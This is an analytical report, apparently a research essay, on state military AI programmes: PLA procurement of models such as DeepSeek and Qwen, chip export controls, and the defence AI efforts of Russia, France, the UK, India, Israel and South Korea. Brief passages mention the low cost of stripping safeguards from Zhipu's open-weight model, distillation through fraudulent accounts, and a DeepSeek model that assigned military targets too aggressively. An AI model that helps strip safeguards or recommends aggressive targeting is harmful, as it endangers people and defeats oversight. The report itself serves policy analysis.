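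The PLA describes its modernisation as three overlapping phases, which *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) traces through the PLA's defence white papers. The first, mechanisation, meant equipping the force with modern vehicles and weapons, and the PLA said in 2020 that it had "basically achieved" this. The second, informatisation, means connecting that equipment through networks, with a target date of 2027. The third, "intelligentisation", first appeared in the 2015 white paper and means using AI and autonomous systems throughout the force, up to and including "machine-on-machine warfare".

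The PLA's main operational concept is to use AI to find and strike weak points in the networks that hold an enemy's forces together, such as those for communications and command. Software that combines data from many sensors would help with this, and a language model that drafts plans might too. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reports that the PLA particularly wants decision-support software because it regards its own officers as a weakness. None of this requires AGI. Janes similarly describes the military priorities of the new five-year plan as AI, uncrewed systems and networked information. The Communist Party controls both the government and the PLA, but mentioning general AI in a national development plan does not amount to ordering the PLA to build it.

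### Estimating PLA spending from tenders

China's official defence budget for 2021 was $209 billion, but the government has not published a detailed breakdown since 2017. Outsiders therefore estimate AI spending from the tender and award notices that PLA units and state arms companies post online. They add up the value of the AI contracts or calculate AI's share of all purchases.

Fedasiuk and colleagues at CSET gathered 66,207 notices from April to November 2020. They searched 18,354 public equipment contracts for 14 keywords, including "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and got 523 matches. They then removed 180 that had little to do with AI, since a search for "learning", for example, also finds contracts for military education. The remaining 343 were 1.9 per cent of the equipment contracts searched.

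Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated AI spending by applying that 1.9 per cent to the whole equipment budget. Equipment took about 41 per cent of Chinese defence spending, or $86 billion, which gives $1.6 billion a year for AI. They call this a floor, because research and secret projects would add to it. But 1.9 per cent is AI's share of the number of contracts, not of their value, so the method gives too high a figure if AI contracts are smaller than contracts for ships and missiles, as seems likely. The 205 AI contracts with a published price were worth only $240,000 on average, and about $49 million in total. On the other hand, about one in 20 of the contracts awarded by the PLA's main service branches involved AI, and applying that share to the equipment budget would give $4.3 billion. The safest conclusion is the study's broader one, that the PLA was spending somewhere in the low billions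 of dollars, roughly as much as the Pentagon at the time.

CSET has since published two larger studies. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined contracts the PLA had awarded, while Probasco and colleagues examined the PLA's requests for bids. Both teams used keywords and language models to sort the notices, and checked part of the results by hand.

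| | Sample | Period | Published value | Share for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk and colleagues | 343 AI contracts | April–November 2020 | About $49 million, from 205 contracts | Not counted |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 AI-related awards | 2023–2024 | $535.5 million, from 2,090 awards | Not counted |
| Probasco and colleagues | Over 9,000 AI-related requests | 2023–2024 | No total | Not counted |

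In the second study, the PLA published 1,039 awards between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, and their total value rose by an eighth. The contracts were still small, averaging about $256,000 among those with a stated price. Probasco and colleagues found that most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. They found no requests for major weapons.

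Nobody has published the share of China's military AI procurement that goes to general-purpose models. In 2020 it must have been tiny. Of the 343 AI contracts, more than a third were for vehicles and 63 were for intelligence and surveillance. One of the closest to a language model was an order for multilingual text software, from a company whose speech recognition program was right 80 per cent of the time. The later studies count language models together with robots, virtual reality and data storage. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by technique because many are too vague and others involve several techniques. The $535.5 million is therefore an upper limit on spending on general-purpose AI under the priced contracts, and the real amount is probably much lower.

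Secrecy limits all these figures. A quarter of the notices from 2020 were marked confidential or secret. The proportion was about 12 per cent for contract awards but more than half for notices setting out a technical requirement, so the PLA seems more willing to reveal what it has bought than what it lacks. Projects that were never posted on the website are missing. Comparing the visible Chinese contracts with the Pentagon's $46 billion request would not show that the PLA is making little effort, because the contracts are a sample of published purchases and Congress has not granted the request. The requests in the 2026 study have also gone offline, and CSET does not identify them individually, so other researchers cannot easily check its reading of them.

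### DeepSeek, Qwen and the PLA

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means the developer publishes the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can download such a model, run it on their own computers and retrain it. DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen family are the best known.

Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of PLA procurement documents that named DeepSeek over about six months in 2025, a very small number for a website that carries around 25,000 notices a day. McFaul and Bresnick have also found requests for models from Alibaba and iFlytek, but had not published a count by April 2026. More examples come from a joint investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released on 20 November. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber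 drills* (2026) reports the investigation's procurement findings.

| Date of notice | Model | What the PLA wanted it for | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A military office network | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | Cyber training, including "intelligent attack" | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | McFaul and Bresnick |
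| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, writing documents, analysing flight paths and images | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Servers for a command system | IANS |
| Not given | DeepSeek | Controlling groups of uncrewed vehicles | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Not given | DeepSeek | "Psychological attack" and propaganda | McFaul and Bresnick |

IANS also describes a notice of 10 July for a DeepSeek cyber range, a set of computers on which staff practise attack and defence. This notice shares some phrases with the March 2025 notice, so both may belong to one project. The House committees identified no real operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

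Most of these requests amount to buying, but the October 2024 notice comes closer to adapting, since the PLA wanted to be able to modify GLM for local use. In a 2024 paper, researchers including some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science described adapting an American open-weight model, an old version of Meta's Llama, to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek in the May 2025 request was probably also a retrained Llama.

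The PLA can get some benefit even from American models it cannot download. Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese military researchers have used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train defence systems. Training one model on another's answers, known as distillation, costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. The House committees say that major Chinese developers have distilled American models on a large scale through fraudulent accounts.

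PLA researchers disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Some at the National University of Defense Technology claim that its design cuts the energy needed for training by about 40 per cent compared with models like GPT-4, with equal accuracy. That comparison is hard to trust because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's energy use. Experts at an army academy warned that one DeepSeek model sometimes suggested risky tactics and assigned targets too aggressively. The Jamestown Foundation also cites Chinese evaluations that found erratic delays and hard-to-reproduce results on a poor network, though the tests were too small to be very reliable. These criticisms are some of the better evidence that the PLA is testing the models, not just buying them for show.

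Open weights let the PLA use a model without the developer's permission, an advantage the Pentagon lacked in its dispute with Anthropic. DeepSeek cannot withdraw a copy that a military unit has already installed, or enforce conditions on its use. But the PLA still depends on companies to train better models.

### Is the PLA training a frontier model?

There is no public evidence that the Chinese state is developing its own general-purpose AI to rival the leading commercial models. McFaul and Bresnick write that, to their knowledge, commercial laboratories and not the Chinese government develop the country's most capable models. The army's tenders support this claim, although McFaul and Bresnick have a stake in it. They want tighter controls on chip exports, and the case for controls is stronger if slowing the companies also slows the army.

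The May 2025 request in the table was for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips. These could run an existing model or retrain a small one, but they would need about 1,000 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 3's, at the rates used in the earlier cost estimate. Completing a run of that size in 100 days would take $2.6 billion of chips. All the priced AI contracts of 2023 and 2024 together would have paid for about a fifth of them.

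A secret programme would not appear in any of these figures. The PLA would have good reason to hide one, and the National University of Defense Technology has long experience with supercomputers. Such a programme would still need tens of thousands of advanced chips, which are scarce in China, and people who know how to train a very large model, most of whom work for companies. State-backed civilian laboratories, such as the Beijing Institute for General AI, pursue general intelligence, but this does not show that the PLA directs their work.

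The PLA may also have little reason to train its own model. The House committees cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release five months earlier. Removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model would take a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An American developer might have commercial reasons to exaggerate a Chinese rival's abilities, but the US government's standards institute also rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber work. A PLA unit could get these abilities for the cost of the servers.

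### Does military-civil fusion work?

Military-civil fusion is meant to move civilian technology into the PLA. Hu Jintao introduced the policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of his defence policy. It builds on an idea from 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms companies to make civilian goods, but Xi mainly wants technology to reach the PLA from the wider economy.

For AI, the process starts with national plans, which local governments use to write their own. CSET has translated one of these local plans, the *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology*, which officials wrote to carry out the 2017 strategy. The PLA then advertises contracts on a public website, where companies with no military background can bid. According to McFaul and colleagues, a company that wins one may qualify for subsidies and for later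 contracts that the PLA does not advertise. That may be why 3,789 organisations bid for AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024, although most of the contracts were small and only 1,560 organisations won any.

The contract winners are the best evidence that the policy works. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organisations with at least two contracts and found that nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions, and two-thirds of the companies were founded after 2010. Jamestown also found that private companies won most of the contracts for tools based on DeepSeek.

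Some of the evidence against it comes from the same study. Eleven of the 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence links, such as China Electronics Technology Group. The count of private suppliers relies on companies' own descriptions of their ownership, and some probably have undisclosed state ties. The sample also favours newcomers. As Probasco and colleagues explain, the PLA uses public requests especially to reach companies it has not worked with before, so its established suppliers may get much of their work through other channels. McFaul and colleagues themselves are unsure whether the policy caused the trend. Private companies lead much of China's AI industry, so the PLA would probably have ended up buying from them even without the policy.

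For general-purpose models, the policy may not matter much. A small company can download DeepSeek, install it on a server and sell the server to the PLA without DeepSeek's knowledge. Fusion would make more difference if it led a laboratory to train a model specially for the military or hand over an unpublished one. The closest evidence of such a relationship concerns Zhipu. The House committees report that people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the unit and Zhipu, but do not say what the visitors discussed. The committees' Republican chairmen are campaigning against the use of Chinese models in American companies, and part of the committees' evidence is classified, so it is hard to say how much weight to give the visits.

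### What chip controls do to the PLA

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but the PLA continues to ask for them. McFaul and Bresnick say that the PLA published hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In July 2024, one unit asked to rent time on a supercomputer from a supplier that could provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that the PLA would not rely on American chips because of the security risk. The requests show that some units would like to use them, whether or not they received any, but many other notices require Chinese technology.

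Small orders are hard to stop, because sixteen chips fit in a couple of servers and can be bought through a middleman. Of the 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the PLA that CSET identified in 2020, only 8 per cent were on American export control or sanctions lists, and some specialised in reselling foreign parts. The PLA can also use Chinese chips for many purposes. 100 Trust, a private company in Shanxi province, builds its machines mainly around Huawei's chips and has sold AI hardware worth tens of millions of yuan to the PLA and other defence bodies.

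The controls probably affect the PLA more through the companies whose models it uses. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, finds that a shortage of computing power forces Chinese developers to choose between improving their models now and preparing for more sanctions. If the shortage makes DeepSeek's next model late or weak, the PLA's will be too. But the controls do little to keep the PLA from using a model that is already public, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. They are therefore a much greater obstacle to developing a frontier model than to buying or adapting one. The Trump administration also loosened the controls in December 2025 by opening a way to license exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

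### Is Beijing trying to build AGI?

Some China specialists think the government is backing a drive towards AGI, while others think its policy is mainly to spread useful AI through the economy.

The five-year plan is the strongest new evidence for a drive. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Earlier AI plans also used the term, but they may have been less important or may have meant general-purpose AI. A participant in the online discussion argued that a five-year plan matters more because provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on carrying it out. If so, officials might spend substantial sums in response to even a brief mention. The money available includes an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups. RAND adds that local governments have set up their own AI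 laboratories and that Beijing is building a national network to share computing power. The House committees say that state funds and subsidised computing are helping leading developers survive heavy losses.

RAND makes the best case for the other reading, finding that American policymakers sometimes talk of a race to AGI, while the discussion in Beijing is less abstract and concentrates on industry. The Chinese government wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion to other industries, such as manufacturing, health care and farming. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the five-year plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", even though Chinese developers were behind seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models that March. The House committees are unlikely to play down Chinese ambitions, but they too describe a strategy of winning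 customers around the world with cheap open-weight models and making those customers dependent.

The five-year plan's wording also favours the economic reading. Where the government has decided to build something, it often gives a number, such as 500,000 new mobile base stations or about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power. It promises only to explore general AI. This is not conclusive, because the plan also has no numbers for most of its other scientific aims, including nuclear fusion, on which China is clearly working hard.

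State subsidies for chips, data centres and start-ups are weaker evidence of a general AI programme than they look, because a government that wanted better factory software would pay for them too. The plan's most quoted line uses the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which could mean either general-purpose AI, which Chinese companies already sell, or AGI. Even if it means AGI, the government has given it less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages.

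On the published evidence, the economic reading better explains where most of the government's effort goes. It does not rule out a smaller effort to build AGI, which China could afford alongside everything else. Neither reading depends on the PLA, whose public requests are for help with things it already does, such as tracking ships and choosing targets. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, which summarises CSET researchers' analysis of three years of PLA requests, describes an army experimenting widely with current technology. One participant in the online discussion expected more detailed policies to follow the five-year plan. A policy that gave general AI an office, a budget and a deadline would be better evidence of a drive towards AGI than any translation of the present phrase.

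## Russia, Europe, India and other states: ambitions against means

Russia, France, the United Kingdom, India, Israel and South Korea all want more AI in their armed forces. None has publicly told its military to train a frontier model. South Korea comes closest to developing one, but through a civilian programme under its science ministry.

The table compares the six states. A blank cell means the figure is missing, not that it is zero. "The leaders" are the American and Chinese companies with the most capable models.

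| State | Stated military aim | Annual defence AI budget | Compute under state control | Domestic frontier laboratory | Level of involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Superiority through AI (2026) | Gap | Gap | None | Buying or adapting |
| France | Sovereign control of its AI tools (2026) | Gap | One classified supercomputer (2025), size a gap | Mistral, behind the leaders | Buying and adapting |
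| United Kingdom | Rapid adoption (2026) | £75 million (average, 2026–30) | Gap | Google DeepMind, American-owned | Buying |
| India | Its own "AI layer" (2026) | About 320 crore rupees (from figures of 2022 and 2024) | Gap | None | Mostly narrow AI so far |
| Israel | A technological edge (2025) | Gap | Gap | None | Adapting, or training small models |
| South Korea | Sovereign AI for its forces (2026) | 361 billion won (proposed, 2027) | Up to 37,000 chips, civilian (forecast for end of 2026) | Three companies in a state contest, behind the leaders | Buying and adapting; developing on the civilian side |

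The three budget figures are roughly $100 million, $35 million and $270 million a year. They can't be ranked reliably because the British figure covers only programmes with AI in their names, while the South Korean one includes robots and older IT projects. Even the largest would buy only about a tenth of the chips needed for a 100-day training run the size of Grok 3's.

### Russia

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. The military goals that followed were narrower than this remark, which people still quote as evidence of a Russian drive for dominance. In 2018 the chief of the general staff set a target of robotising a third of Russia's military equipment, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à l'Ukraine, la Russie mise sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).

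Russia now uses general-purpose AI. On 17 July 2026 the defence ministry announced that its command bodies use a recommendation system based on a large language model every day, and that it had introduced the system ahead of schedule. L'Antidiplomatico's *Russia, IA e droni al centro della trasformazione militare* (2026) calls the system internal, which could mean that Russians trained the model or only that it runs on the ministry's own computers. The accounts cited here include no test results from the ministry. Sberbank and Yandex, two large Russian companies, train language models, so a Russian model is possible. But Russian businesses increasingly use Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, according to the Ukrainian outlet UA.News' *У Держдумі РФ закликали готуватися до війни з використанням ШІ* (2026). The head of the Russian parliament's digital committee wants the country to rely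 less on foreign AI.

Chips and people are probably bigger obstacles to a Russian frontier model than money. Western governments have restricted chip sales to Russia since 2022, and Russia has no factory that can make advanced AI chips, so a large training run would need smuggled or Chinese hardware. In December 2022 Russia's digital minister said that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the industry's staff, were abroad, but that most still worked for Russian companies.

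Russia planned to spend 12.1 trillion roubles ($144 billion) on defence in 2026. The chips for a training run the size of Grok 3's would cost less than 2 per cent of that, but the war takes priority in the budget. About three-quarters of the budget is secret, according to Ukrainian military intelligence figures in LB.ua's *ГУР* (2026). The published part includes 10.2 billion roubles ($122 million) for developing and producing drones, which is almost certainly a small fraction of the real total. The defence ministry says that drone deliveries more than doubled in a year. LB.ua also reports 687.6 billion roubles for buying drones for the National Guard. This figure is hard to believe, because it is about 67 times the published sum for developing and producing drones, and the National Guard mainly handles internal security.

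TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* (2025) describes AI as a technology to use across Russia's 2027–2036 armaments programme, not as a separate priority. The Kremlin's priorities for the programme include nuclear forces, air defence, electronic warfare and uncrewed systems. The government plans to spend 17.1 trillion roubles on defence in 2027, but it has doubled its forecast for the 2026 budget deficit, according to a Reuters report published by cash.ch, *Russland plant 2027 höchste Militärausgaben seit Kriegsbeginn* (2026).

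### France

France has a defence AI agency, a classified supercomputer and a domestic company that trains large language models. The agency, AMIAD, started work in the summer of 2024 to co-ordinate projects that parts of the armed forces had been running separately. The armed forces ministry announced the supercomputer that June. *France preps Europe's fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI* (Ruitenberg, 2024) reported that it would be the fastest of its kind in Europe. It has been available since September 2025, according to KultureGeek's *Le français Mistral AI signe avec le ministère des Armées*.

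Mistral, founded in 2023, signed an agreement on 16 December 2025 that gives all of France's armed forces, and public bodies such as the atomic energy commission, access to its models, software and engineers. LeMagIT's *Le ministère des Armées officialise son accord-cadre avec Mistral AI* (2026) reports that Mistral will customise its models with military data and run them on French infrastructure, so this is a clear case of adapting existing models. The contract lasts three years and its value is secret, according to The Insider's *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI*.

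The first planned uses were clerical, such as transcription and translation. *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the ministry was using Mistral's models in its Pendragon robot unit, as well as to draft arms contracts and plan naval missions.

Besides relying on Mistral, the ministry has its own chatbot and translation service, GenIAl, which its staff launched in December 2024. It runs open-weight models on military computers and had passed 100,000 users by the end of 2025. The ministry built it in-house partly to avoid the delays and costs of outside contractors.

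Connecting AI to weapons is harder, because the manufacturers control the software in their systems. France's arms procurement agency is therefore reviewing its contract clauses to force suppliers to accept AI from start-ups and AMIAD, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026).

### The United Kingdom

The 2025 Strategic Defence Review argued that whoever gets new technology to its troops fastest will win. The money followed a year later in the UK government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), which allots £298 billion to defence over four years. Four programmes are specifically for AI:

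- £100 million for Taskforce RAID, which is meant to deliver AI to the forces in sprints of six to nine months
- £100 million for Project FRONTIER and related work
- £80 million for software to help army commanders make decisions
- £20 million for analysing underwater surveillance data

These add up to £300 million, or 0.1 per cent of the total. Uncrewed and autonomous systems get over £5 billion. The £300 million understates British spending on AI, since larger projects such as the £1.8 billion Digital Targeting Web also use AI. Nobody has published how much of those projects' cost is for AI.

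FRONTIER is a project to buy frontier AI rather than build a frontier model, at least at first. The government says its money will help to prepare for "Transformational AI", but in its notice to suppliers, *Programme Frontier* (2026), the Ministry of Defence asks for products that can defend military networks within months and says it is "not looking for proposals to develop new capabilities". It expects the first contracts to be worth about £8 million.

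The government also calls computing power "a critical limiting factor" and cites this as a reason to expand FRONTIER. But the whole £100 million would buy only about a twentieth of the chips needed for a training run the size of Grok 3's. Political turnover may put even this funding at risk. *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (Drone Wars UK, 2026) points out that Dan Jarvis, the defence secretary who signed the plan's foreword, has already lost the job and that the country has a new prime minister. The ministry must publish its first progress report by July 2027.

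### India and Israel

India's defence secretary, Rajesh Kumar Singh, said in October 2026, "We have to develop our own AI layer for our military services." According to IBC World News' *India advances military AI, missile production and air defence*, he wants the layer to support decisions, find targets and combine data, and is working with the government's civilian AI mission to obtain the computers needed.

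India's known military AI budgets are tiny compared with this aim. Financial Express' *Is AI taking over modern warfare?* gives a headline figure of 400 crore rupees a year (a crore is ten million), but the amounts it lists add up to only 320 crore. The army, navy and air force were each allocating 100 crore a year in 2022, and a 2024 analysis put the Defence AI Project Agency's funding at 100 crore over five years, or 20 crore a year. The total is 0.04 per cent of the defence budget of 7.85 lakh crore (7.85 trillion) rupees reported in Asianet Newsable's *Rajnath Singh Chairs Consultative Committee Meet on Defence Modernisation*. Actual spending may well have risen since the 2025 conflict with Pakistan, in which the army says it used AI to locate targets.

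India's civilian AI mission may not be able to make up the difference. The government halved the mission's funding to 1,000 crore rupees in its 2026 budget. Mint's *AI mentioned 11 times, but budget cut* (2026) attributes the cut to a preference for specific applications over large investments. Analysts interviewed in Bhattacharjya's *The future in the present* (2026) warn that India will fall further behind the United States and China unless its forces adopt AI faster.

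Israel publishes much less about its military AI. Its defence ministry created an administration for AI and autonomy in January 2025. That March, the *Guardian* and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, the signals intelligence service, had trained a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations. Such a model could be very useful to an intelligence service, but it is a specialist tool, not a rival to the leading commercial models. Israel also relies on foreign companies for computing. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud services to an Israeli military unit after reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

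### South Korea

South Korea's government proposed 361 billion won for defence AI in 2027, up from 160 billion in 2026. Part of the increase comes from the ministry moving some existing IT and weapons projects into a new "defence AI" programme, according to 오 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 'KF-21 후속 양산·핵잠 착수' 73조 국방예산… AI·드론에 돈 몰린다*. Much of the new money is for machines rather than language models. For example, the armed forces would get 43 billion won to test robots and other physical AI in transport, on bases and on guard duty, according to OhmyNews' *내년도 국방예산 73조 2777억 원... 사상 처음으로 70조 원 돌파* (2026). New research on sovereign AI would get only 6 billion won.

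South Korea's military computing is at an early stage. The defence ministry has a generative AI service called GeDAI and is spending 21.6 billion won on a pilot set of AI servers for it. ZDNet Korea's *군 특화 'AI 슈퍼컴' 만든다…국방부, GPU 실증 프로젝트 시동* (2026) also mentions a plan for up to 50,000 AI chips for defence by 2030. The government's civilian target originally had the same size and date, so the two plans may refer to the same chips. The ministry will not finish planning its joint data centre until the second half of 2027, according to *육·해·공에 흩어진 GPU 통합…국방AI데이터센터 밑그림 착수* (강, 2026).

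A private company may deploy defence AI before the state does. Hanwha Aerospace, an arms manufacturer, is spending 10 trillion won ($7.5 billion) on the first phase of a defence data centre that it hopes to open in July 2028. In UA.News' *Hanwha Aerospace builds defense AI data center in South Korea*, Hanwha, which has an obvious interest in the estimate, claims that its approach could bring defence AI into use four to five years sooner than a state project.

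South Korea's civilian AI programme is far more ambitious than its military one. President Lee Jae Myung said in November that he wanted a South Korean model with "world-leading performance" and called it "a national strategic asset" (The Straits Times, *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*, 2026). In December parliament passed a science budget with 4.6 trillion won ($3.5 billion) for AI chips, data and training specialists (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Science Ministry sets 2027 budget at $22.5B with focus on AI transformation*, 2026). This AI funding is almost 13 times the proposed defence AI budget. Three groups, led by LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage, remain in the government's contest to build a national model (Lee, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, 2026).

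### What "sovereign" means

The Korea Times' *KAI, Naver team up to develop defense AI platform* (2026) defines sovereign AI as systems that a country develops and operates independently to suit its own data, language, laws and security needs. Most defence ministries accept less independence than this. They want to decide where a model runs and who sees their data, and to be sure that nobody abroad can switch it off.

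The French ministry justifies its agreement with Mistral by saying it provides "une maîtrise souveraine des outils utilisés" (sovereign control of the tools it uses), according to Clubic's *Le Français Mistral AI signe un accord majeur et historique* (2026). British officials may mark down bids for FRONTIER that rely on services hosted or controlled abroad, unless the bidder can show how Britain would take control of them. Singh wants an Indian system because military data is sensitive. The Pentagon's request for "sovereign" infrastructure is also about ownership, in this case who owns the data centres. None of these aims requires the best model, and a ministry might accept a weaker one to get more control.

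South Korea's president wants a world-leading model, but worry about losing access to foreign ones also sped up the country's plan for a national cybersecurity model, according to Park's *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (2026). The state is a junior partner in that project, lending up to 256 Nvidia chips for ten months while the internet company Naver plans to contribute 4,000, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026).

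Countries that control a model rarely control the hardware it runs on. Mistral has close ties to Nvidia, and South Korea is buying Nvidia's chips for its national model. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Palantir, cloud et IA militaire, les nouvelles dépendances de la défense française* (2026) warns that dependence on American technology could limit the French forces' freedom of action. Relying on a chip supplier, which can refuse to sell the next generation, carries less risk of sudden disruption than relying on a company that runs the model on its own servers and can cut off a customer overnight.

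### Could only two states run a frontier programme?

American and Chinese companies make nearly all the most capable models. South Korea's budget is the best test of whether another state could make one. The science ministry's proposal included 3.85 trillion won ($2.9 billion) for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation chips, according to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. That is slightly more than the estimated $2.6 billion cost of the chips for a 100-day training run the size of Grok 3's. But the proposal works out at about $290,000 a chip, so it presumably also covers servers, networks and other costs.

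A middle power can therefore afford to train a large model. Catching up is harder, because the leaders have moved on since Grok 3 came out in early 2025. SK Telecom said its A.X K1 model scored 89.8 on a mathematics test, just ahead of DeepSeek V3.1 on 88.4, according to Computer Weekly's *South Korea debuts foundation model in sovereign AI push*. That was a good result, but neither model was at the frontier.

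To stay near the frontier, a middle power would need new chips every few years, electricity, good data and a team that has trained large models before. South Korea is trying to buy data as well as chips, with 800 billion won for about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of high-quality text and other material. It also has to concentrate its resources, and critics of its national contest say the government spread its chips among too many companies at the start. Its spending is still small beside that of private companies. In 2025 the government hoped to have up to 37,000 AI chips by the end of 2026, while Meta alone was aiming for 1.3 million by the end of 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't earmarks over $1.44 billion to acquire 50,000 GPUs* (2025).

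The claim is stronger if it refers to a programme that no other government could stop. South Korea, France and the United Kingdom all depend on American-designed chips, whose export Washington can restrict. But China barely meets that standard, since it is short of advanced chips, and even the United States relies on factories in Taiwan.

### Open-weight models and joint projects

Open-weight models let a middle power avoid training its own from scratch. South Korea's defence research agency already runs about ten language models and plans to build its services on foreign models first, then replace them with South Korean ones, according to ZDNet Korea's *[현장] 토종 AI, 국방 소요 10%도 못 채워…"민간 모델 파인튜닝 핵심* (2026). The article also reports that an executive at SIA, which makes models for satellite images, argued that the armed forces should retrain private companies' models on military data. He would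 profit from this, but France's experience with GenIAl suggests that the approach is practical, at least for office work.

Critics doubt that retraining is enough. A manager at the software company MakinaRocks found that South Korean models met only about 10 per cent of the military's technical requirements. He blamed a shortage of military data, which a bigger model would not fix. The chief executive of Upstage worries instead that building specialised models for defence and other fields could set back the country's competitiveness in AI, according to 이 (2026), in *[현장] "국방 AI, 모델만으론 안 돼…초지능·파트너십 필요*. Upstage has a stake in the question because it is competing to build the general national model. A researcher at the defence agency pointed out that very large models are hard to run on the military's limited computers. For many military jobs, a smaller model that fits on the available machines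 may be more useful than a frontier model.

Like the PLA, a middle power that uses open-weight models still depends on whoever trains the next version. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, which is awkward for an American ally.

States could in principle share the cost of a frontier model through joint projects. The three defence AI budgets in the table total only about $400 million a year, so a joint model would have to draw on civilian money. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. That would be enough for very large training runs, but the plan is for civilian research and industry. Joint military projects are more limited. The British government, for instance, expects to work on AI with Japan and Italy through their joint fighter aircraft, and with Australia and the United States through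 the AUKUS pact, but it mentions no shared frontier model.

The main difficulty with a joint military model is control. The partners would have to agree on where the model runs, whose secret data goes into it and whether one of them can veto another's use of it in a war. A state that wanted sovereign AI to avoid depending on an American company might not want to depend on allies instead. Giving every partner a full copy of the finished model would remove most of that dependence, but the partners would still need each other to train the next one.

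## What draws AI researchers to military work and what keeps them away

A state with the money and chips for a large model still needs people who can train one. The largest pools of AI talent are in software companies that earn most of their revenue outside defence, according to RAND's *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley*. Armed forces can try to hire these people or buy what their employers make. Hiring depends much more than buying on what researchers think of military work.

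### What researchers say when asked

Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, found that less than a quarter of the people they surveyed felt negative about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding. About 38 per cent felt positive and nearly 40 per cent felt neutral. For the survey, which they ran for CSET between March and May 2020, they emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies, and 160 replied. They were testing an assumption that many commentators made after staff protests at Google in 2018, that American AI specialists did not want to work with the military.

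Only 4 per cent of the people invited replied, and those who dislike the military may have ignored the email. Aiken and colleagues removed references to defence from some invitations, which made no noticeable difference to the response rate. This is mildly reassuring, but it does not prove that respondents were typical.

RAND surveyed 1,178 software engineers and other technical staff in 2021, with a response rate of only 1.1 per cent. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares this survey with another and finds that most respondents in both were open to working with the Pentagon or comfortable with many of its uses of AI. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and its AI centre at the time paid for RAND's project, according to the project's data protection plan, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide*.

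A survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, conducted in 2019 and published in 2021, found more opposition. The respondents had published at leading academic conferences, so they are closer to the people a frontier programme would need than a general sample of software engineers is. They had little trust in national militaries and overwhelmingly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to other military uses, especially logistics.

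### Problems, data and money

When Aiken and colleagues gave respondents a list of possible benefits of Pentagon work, the most popular choice was interesting problems. When respondents gave reasons in their own words, about 65 per cent mentioned doing good and 40 per cent mentioned research or funding. People may prefer to describe their motives as noble when they can choose the words. The list may also have lacked a close equivalent to "doing good", since it offered narrower options such as civic duty.

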